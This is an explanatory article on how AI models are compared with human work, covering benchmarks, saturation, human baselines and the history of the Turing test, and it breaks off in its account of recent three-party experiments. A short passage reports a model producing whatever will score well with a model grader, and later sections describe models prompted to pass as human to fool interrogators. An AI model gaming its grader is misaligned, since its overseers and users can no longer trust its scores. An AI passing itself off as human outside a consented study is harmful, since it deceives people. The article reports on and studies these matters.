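# AI models compared with human work: from the Turing test to current measurements and forecasts

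## How a model's work is compared with a person's

Researchers compare AI models with people by giving both the same work and scoring the results. In 1950, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. Since then, researchers have moved from conversation and board games to exam questions and, in the last few years, to paid work such as repairing software or drafting contracts. Employers use the results to decide which tasks to give to machines, and governments use them to decide which systems need safeguards. Published results often seem to contradict one another, and much of this comes from how testers set up the comparison.

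### The basic terms

A *language model* is a program trained to predict text, and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. It can summarize a lease in seconds. An *agent* is a language model that works in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. Given a folder of receipts, it opens each file, enters the amounts in a spreadsheet, and looks for the error if a total is off.

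Every agent has a *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The scaffold of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of unsolved mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI, provides a command line, a text editor and a to-do list. It ends the run when the model has settled the problem, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its best score was 62.7% with a plain scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to write down, and 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

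A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from history to genetics and on which random guessing earns 25%. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, such as GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, or Claude Fable 5.2 (from the company Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. These models still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement. All measures of this kind cover only work done at a computer, which excludes plumbing, nursing and other physical work.

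### Which tasks, and which people

Even the ranking of models depends on the tasks. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but Fable leads on software benchmarks alone, 167 to 164.

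Those gaps are small compared with the gaps between kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Scores are lower still on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Its tasks run for up to eight hours in a simulated workplace, and the finance task requires finding the facts of an invented company takeover in about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Most benchmarks don't require that kind of search. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that their tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify,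 while at a real workplace it may not even be clear what needs doing.

Testers also have to choose which people to compare a model with. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and for each level took the median number of moves among the players who finished it. GPT-6 Astra, in the more generous scaffold, needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a similar *human baseline* (the human performance with which testers compare a model), taken from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. This baseline makes sense for measuring general mental ability, but it is of little use to someone who wants to compare a model with an accountant.

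METR uses professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as something a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. People who already know the project are far quicker. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale cites a small experiment on one of METR's own code repositories, in which outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At that ratio, a maintainer would need about 7 to 24 minutes to do what takes an outsider two hours.

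A newer complication is that the people in these comparisons may use AI too. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where models build AI agents for a simulated business user, two people attempted each task with the help of an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent under test ran on the same model and did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. The baseline is therefore a person working with a model, which is probably how such work gets done in 2026, but it gives little evidence of what a person can do alone. Two people per task is also a very small sample. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists small samples among the common faults of human baselines, along with missing error margins and different questions for people and models.

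### Who judges, and what counts as success

The cheapest way to check a model's work is with a program that runs its code against a set of tests or checks a proof line by line. The program gives the same result every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. For example, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes real bug reports from open-source software projects and counts a repair as correct when it passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who had written each one. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would have failed the review. Some of these were only untidy, but others broke something else or did not fix the bug.

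The maintainers also reviewed human repairs that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness in its "roughly half" figure. The models, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt each with no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise and resubmit.

An expert or a paying client notices what the tests miss, but their judgment costs much more, and two experts may disagree. Another model can read prose and judge it cheaply, but the model being tested may produce whatever will score well with the grader. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this and that the result may not match what the user wanted.

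The result also depends on what counts as success. On SRE-Bench, where the task is to work out the logic of a program without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure applies to users who can recognise the correct answer among four, and the lower figure applies to everyone else.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks. METR summarises each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on a third of them, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks the model always completes can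 rely on it for those, but someone who doesn't know and needs high reliability throughout has to stick to much shorter tasks. Epoch AI estimates that requiring high reliability can shorten a one-hour horizon more than ten-fold.

### An invented example

Suppose a letting agency has 100 leases to summarise, 15 of which have handwritten changes in the margin about repairs and pets. The agency tries out a model, an employee in her first week, and an agent who has dealt with these landlords for years. The model summarises typed leases perfectly but usually misses the handwritten changes. The table gives the share of summaries that pass, except in its last row.

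| What the agency measures | Model | Newcomer | Experienced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed leases only; a senior colleague reads the summaries | 100% | 73% | 99% |
| All leases; a program checks only rent and dates | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| All leases; a senior colleague reads the summaries | 90% | 70% | 98% |
| Leases with handwriting; a senior colleague reads the summaries | 33% | 53% | 93% |
| Chance that all 20 summaries in a random folder are usable | 12% | under 1% | 67% |

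The last row follows from the third if errors are independent, because the chance of 20 good summaries in a row is then 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 0.12.

The company selling the model could publish the top two rows and call the model superhuman, but a solicitor who has to rely on a whole folder would call it useless. The agency would probably do best to give the model the 85 typed leases and keep the other 15, though no single row shows this.

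### Saturation

A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Timothy B. Lee explains that this left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Developers then stopped using it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score.

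*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models score close to its ceiling and chance alone could explain the differences between them. The paper measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary with a different draw of questions. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and near 0 when the gap is much larger.

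GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is an example. In OpenAI's table of September 2026, the best model scores 96.0% and the fifth-best 93.7%. That gives an R of about 0.28 and a saturation index of 0.93, which counts as very high. The index depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks do not distort the results. With all 198 questions counted, the index drops to 0.34.

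Their headline result, that 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, is less certain than it sounds, because only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, when they counted every question themselves. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, which makes comparisons between them more trustworthy, such as the finding that older tests and tests with fewer questions tend to be more saturated. Keeping questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to be sure.

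Saturation can be good news because, if the questions were sound, it means that models can now do the task. But a saturated test can no longer distinguish the best models, so researchers build a harder one, which saturates in turn. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a conversation with two of the group's benchmark builders, the host estimates that most new tests last months and very good ones a year or two. One of the builders, Tom Adamczewski, designed a test called MirrorCode to be really hard. It requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models had mastered many of its early tasks before he could release it. His colleague Greg Burnham is not worried. He argues that researchers can build a new benchmark as long as someone wants a task done and the model fails at it after half a day's effort.

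With the top tier of FrontierMath nearly exhausted, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned to 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted solutions to 17 of the 68, most of them from outside the benchmark's official runs. METR's software tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably by May, so the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer ones.

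*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more information from old tests on which models already score near the top. Two models can answer an easy question correctly in different ways, so the researchers had a judge model compare the full records of their work. They used these comparisons to predict performance on harder questions, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method underestimated the first "reasoning" models of early 2025, which is a serious weakness because people most want such a method to catch sudden jumps in ability.

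### Reinforcement learning

Scores climb so fast partly because of how companies train their models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards those that scored well. This needs a quick and dependable score, which is available in code and mathematics because a program can run the tests or check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in both. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction.

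A benchmark with an automatic grader has the same form as a training exercise. In a January note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) observed that to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate real-world ability, one must in effect build more realistic exercises than the AI companies build for training. Automatic grading also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Models therefore get more practice and testing on *verifiable tasks*, whose success a program can check, than on *judgement tasks*, whose quality only an informed person can assess.

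## Turing's 1950 imitation game

In 1950, when only a few computers existed, Alan Turing was writing programs for one at the University of Manchester. That October, the philosophy journal *Mind* published his best-known paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The paper opens with the question of whether machines can think but drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would have required definitions of "machine" and "think", and Turing thought it absurd to take these from ordinary usage, because that would settle the question by something like an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a parlour game, the imitation game, now known as the Turing test.

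Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, remembered him reading passages of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Gandy thought Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda, to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines. That may be why Turing left the rules of the game rather loose.

### The game

Turing first describes the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator can ask them anything and has to work out which is the woman. They type their answers so that their voices don't reveal which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, for example, he may claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that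 she is the woman doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. The human baseline is therefore how often the man deceives the interrogator. A few pages later in the paper, a man plays the woman's role. Most later versions omit the opening game between a man and a woman. Proudfoot's *The Turing Test* (2024), for example, defines the game without it.

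Turing limited the machines in the game to digital computers. This excludes fewer machines than it seems to, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states.

Turing liked the game because it separates a person's intellect from their body, and because questions can cover almost any subject. In his examples, a witness asked to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge declines, saying he never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because otherwise its accuracy would give it away.

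Turing saw a weakness in this design. A man who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but fail to pass as a man. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success in the game is therefore meant as evidence of thinking, but failure does not show that a machine cannot think.

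### A forecast that became a pass mark

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester machine could store about 165,000 digits, and he estimated that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained 2 × 10⁹. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and thought that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the program if none of their work had to be discarded.

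Many people have read the 70% figure as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. Turing presented it as a belief, and a few lines later he defended such conjectures because they suggest useful research. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is also doing much better than chance. Turing's own standard was whether the machine fooled interrogators as often as a man did when the game was played between a man and a woman, and he gave no number for it. A machine that fooled interrogators in 30% of games would fall short if men fooled them in 45%, but would do better than the men if they managed only 20%.

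Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, finds Turing's paper equivocal about whether a machine must be indistinguishable from a person for a lifetime or only fool enough people enough of the time. Language models have passed versions of the test, well after the date Turing predicted. Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object, but people still object.

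### Objections Turing answered

In the paper, Turing replied to nine objections. One was based on telepathy, and he took it seriously enough to suggest a telepathy-proof room. Three of the others still come up in arguments about AI.

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, because the only way to be sure would be to be that person. In practice people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would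 call this an easy contrivance if the machine could keep it up. His reply works against a critic who demands certainty, but less well against one who has other grounds for crediting people with feelings, such as their being built like him. Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think one had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

Other critics accept that machines can do many things but claim they will never do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job with very little storage. He dismissed the strawberries example because he thought any attempt to build a machine that enjoyed them would be idiotic. He thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused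 faults in the machinery with false conclusions, which a machine in perfect order can easily reach. Models now use words properly, which was on his list of supposed impossibilities. But the failure of past predictions of this kind does not prove that the next one will fail, because that would be the same kind of generalisation he was criticising.

The remaining objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he planned but never completed, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing pointed out that she was describing what the evidence of her time suggested. He answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, by saying that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry.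 He expected critics to credit the surprise to him rather than the machine. His better argument is that people wrongly assume that someone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The solutions to old Erdős problems that Epoch AI counted this autumn illustrate this, since they follow from mathematics that people already had but nobody had worked them out.

### The child machine

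Turing's fuller answer to Lovelace was that people could build a machine that learns. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be easy to write. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but thought it would go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

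Turing suggested teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. Whatever it did just before a punishment should become less likely, and whatever it did just before a reward more likely, which is close to reinforcement learning as AI companies now use it. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. The machine therefore also needed an "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give it facts and orders. Language models get most of what they know through such a channel, by learning to predict text before any training with rewards. Turing guessed that a machine would need about as much teaching as a human child. This was far too low,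 since language models are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Turing had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He argued that the teacher of such a machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it, so it makes little sense to claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

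### Passing without thinking

Turing's critics have mostly attacked the inference that a machine that gives good answers has a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man finds his hamburger burnt and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it.

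Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he hands back the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He also answers questions in English, which he does understand, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since he does everything with the Chinese that a computer would do.

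The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this view, the example makes people look for understanding in the wrong agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a man's kidney weighs about 150 grams and the man does not. Searle also argued that the Chinese-processing part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, and has no idea that the story is about hamburgers. But his opponents deny this, so he seems to beg the question, as he accuses them of doing.

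Searle also conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he would find it rational, even irresistible, to credit it with a mind until he learned that a program produced the behaviour. He and Turing therefore differ less over what to conclude from a good conversation than over what should make someone withdraw that conclusion. The Chinese room argument assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room would be useful to anyone who only needs a correct answer in Chinese.

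A year after Searle, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that only looks up replies in a list of conversations. In an hour, two people can type only a finite number of different conversations. Suppose a very large team lists every one in which the second party's remarks make sense. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it repeats this after each reply. The machine gives a sensible reply to anything, but in Block's view it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every remark. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

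The list of conversations that Block's machine needs would be too large to build. He assumes 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation and 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter because the machine only has to be logically possible. His target is a claim about what intelligence is. The argument succeeds against that claim, but it gives much less reason to doubt the intelligence of an actual machine that can hold a long conversation on any subject, since no actual machine could work from a complete list. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities, and one could add that condition to the definition of intelligence. Block answers that anyone who adds it has agreed with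 him that the inner workings matter.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One test would be to ask it about the week's news. Block had already considered this, and thought that an intelligent person cut off from the news, like Robinson Crusoe, would do no better. His worry does apply to current tests on a smaller scale. If a model saw a benchmark's questions and answers in training, its score may partly reflect the work of whoever wrote the answers.

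### Thinking without passing

French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but argues that almost nothing except a human could pass. French imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet planes and bats all fail. In French's view, Turing's game tests for human intelligence as the radar test does for seagull flight.

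French based his argument on questions that draw on associations people pick up without noticing. Examples include how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, how plausible "Flugly" is as the name of a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, and how well dry leaves work as hiding places. The interrogator polls some people beforehand, then sees which witness answers more like them. French thought that a computer could match the human answers only if it had lived as people do. Even a person with eyes on their knees would be found out, because they would experience bicycles and crowded hallways differently. He repeated the claim ten years later in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000).

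Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to answer French's questions. For the name "Flugly", he counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", and converted the results to a scale from 1 to 10. The actress got 1, the accountant 2 and the teddy bear 10, which is the order French expected. The evidence is thin, since the actress's score rested on a single page, about a milk advertisement, which matched because of the word "Fluid". Wet bath towels and hospital corridors both got a middling 5 for their smell because the search found nothing either way. But Turney was right that text contains much of what people learn from experience. Language models trained on text have since passed the test, although French had in mind a stricter interrogator, one who had polled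 people on the questions beforehand.

Turney agreed with French on the larger point that the test requires a specifically human kind of intelligence. Current models show how odd that requirement is, because they have to hide what they do better than people in order to pass.

### The Loebner Prize

The first public contest based on the game took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York maker of theatre equipment, put up the prize. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the event, at which he was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass an open test, so they limited each program and each human witness to one topic. The ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Rented computers broke down, which left six programs and two of the four human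 witnesses, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

The two humans ranked highest on average, but five of the ten judges classified a program by Joseph Weintraub as human. The program picked out keywords and turned the judge's own sentences back into questions, often with the pronouns wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, had used the same tricks in the 1960s. Shieber attributes the success of Weintraub's program to his choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", since a judge who expects whimsy will forgive nonsense. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them on the grounds that no human would know so much.

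If 70% were the pass mark, Weintraub's program would have passed easily, nine years before Turing's date. Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the Turing test until the prize committee threatened to sue. The scoring probably inflated the result. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown there were exactly two, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to label a machine as human.

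Shieber's main criticism is that limiting the topic does not make the task any easier to judge. Finance is a topic, whereas withdrawing money from an account is a task that a system can be checked on. He also thought that a yearly prize for something far out of reach rewards tricks. He imagined a prize for human flight founded in 1492, whose first winner has springs on his shoes. With the next contest only a year away, everyone builds bigger springs because nobody has time to invent the wing. He had seen something similar in contests for language-processing programs, where entrants moved towards keyword-spotting and other engineering tricks.

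Loebner's reply, *Why a Loebner Prize*, argues that a dependable yearly prize does leave time for long-term work, because there will always be another one, and that primitive winners encourage others to enter. He adds that better springs would have spared Mozart a sore backside on the mail coach to Vienna in 1781. Loebner (2003) makes a stronger point: from 1995 the judges could discuss anything and use trick questions, so he could reasonably ask how his contest still differed from the one Turing described. This answers the objection to the rules but not the one about springs. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, objected in "How to pass the Turing test by cheating" that the test relies solely on the ability to fool people, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*.

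### Talk and work

The imitation game tests whether an interrogator can tell a machine's typed conversation from a person's. The judge does not know who produced which answer, and the person and the machine face the same questions. Both features are useful in any comparison of machines with people. But Turing ruled out practical demonstrations, so witnesses may boast of their strength or heroism without having to prove it. The interrogator can set problems, such as the sum and the chess position in Turing's examples, but the answers matter only as clues to who gave them. Turing's imagined witness could refuse to write a sonnet without giving itself away, since many people would refuse, and a wrong sum may even help a machine pass as human. In the 1991 Loebner Prize contest, some judges took a human participant, Cynthia Clay, for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare. A client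 who orders a lease summary or a set of accounts, by contrast, wants the figures to be right and may not care who produced them.

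## The experiments in which language models passed the Turing test

In 2023 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, put a version of Turing's game on a website. Visitors exchanged messages with a hidden "witness" and then said whether it was a person or a machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed as human more often than GPT-3.5, and more often than GPT-4 under several of the prompts (written instructions) the researchers tried. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed 49.7% of the time over 855 games, while real people passed 66% of the time.

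A much larger public game, "Human or Not?", drew over 1.5 million players in its first month. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players correctly guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot in 68% of the two-minute chats, and in 60% of those with a bot.

### One witness, then two

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a controlled Turing test with 500 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some acted as human witnesses. The others were interrogators, who each spent five minutes questioning either one of these people or GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The plausible range for GPT-4 was 44% to 63%, which includes 50%, so Jones and Bergen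 concluded that people could not tell it from a human.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Interrogators called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so as a group they noticed some difference. When they question one witness at a time, whether a model reaches 50% also depends on how trusting they are. An interrogator who suspects everyone will call GPT-4 a machine without noticing any sign that it is one.

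Turing's arrangement, with a person and a machine side by side, avoids this. An interrogator who guesses will pick the machine as the human half the time, however suspicious they are, so the chance level is 50%. The machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human.

Older models did poorly in this version of the test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) used three players, a warm-up and no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo failed.

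### The three-party results

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first three-party test that a machine passed. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), adds a longer replication.

The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, then ran the same experiment on two groups, first 126 psychology students in San Diego and then 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw a split screen with one conversation on each side and could write messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, or earlier if they were sure, they chose the witness they thought was human. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. The software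 delayed the machines' replies in proportion to their length so that interrogators could not identify a machine by its speed.

The systems tested were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, LLaMA-3.1-405B from Meta, and two baselines, GPT-4o and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA took the test both with and without instructions to adopt a particular personality, or "persona".

| System | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups | 95% interval |
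|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 72.8% (185 of 254) | 67–78% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56.3% (139 of 247) | 50–62% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38.2% (47 of 123) | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 35.5% (50 of 141) | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23.3% (31 of 133) | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21.6% (27 of 125) | 15–30% |

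The last column is calculated from the counts, assuming that the games are independent. But each interrogator judged up to four games, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

A machine passes this test when interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a person. A small or careless experiment can also produce that result, so the researchers included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, which suggests they were paying enough attention to catch a poor imitation.

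The argument is still somewhat weak for LLaMA. Its 56% win rate averages two groups that leaned in opposite directions, and the 108 student games are consistent with a win rate anywhere from 36% to 55%, so students may have had some ability to spot it. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance, so it does not have this problem.

Interrogators judged ELIZA to be human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o did no better. Several picked ELIZA because it did not fit their idea of an AI, and one doubted that an AI would be so rude. Some interrogators may have been gullible, but these reasons suggest that gullibility does not fully explain the result.

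### The persona prompt

The persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The plainer prompt told the model only that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts included the rules of the game, recent news that the model could not have learned in training, and details that would be common knowledge among participants, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses on offer at San Diego.

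Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by more than half and was not significantly higher than ELIZA's in either group. One could therefore say that the researchers passed the test, since they worked out how a convincing person writes and the model only followed instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming, and that a model with no instructions would fail trivially by admitting what it is. A developer could also train the same behaviour into a model, so that it needed no prompt. On this view, the persona is part of the system under test. This seems right if the question is whether people can deploy a machine that passes as human, which they evidently can. But it leaves open whether the model understands what makes someone seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen doubted that these models could work that out unaided.

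A newer model, GPT-5.2, can apparently pass the Turing test with a prompt it wrote itself. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. They described the experiment to the model and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details, hesitates, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. Judges then made 17 correct and 16 incorrect choices, and three were undecided. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, because models see less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

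With only 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The software also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed length as a clue for the judges and gave the model information that a human imitator would not have.

### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, sums and chess. In the three-party experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried out a joke. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A game can fall into several categories.)

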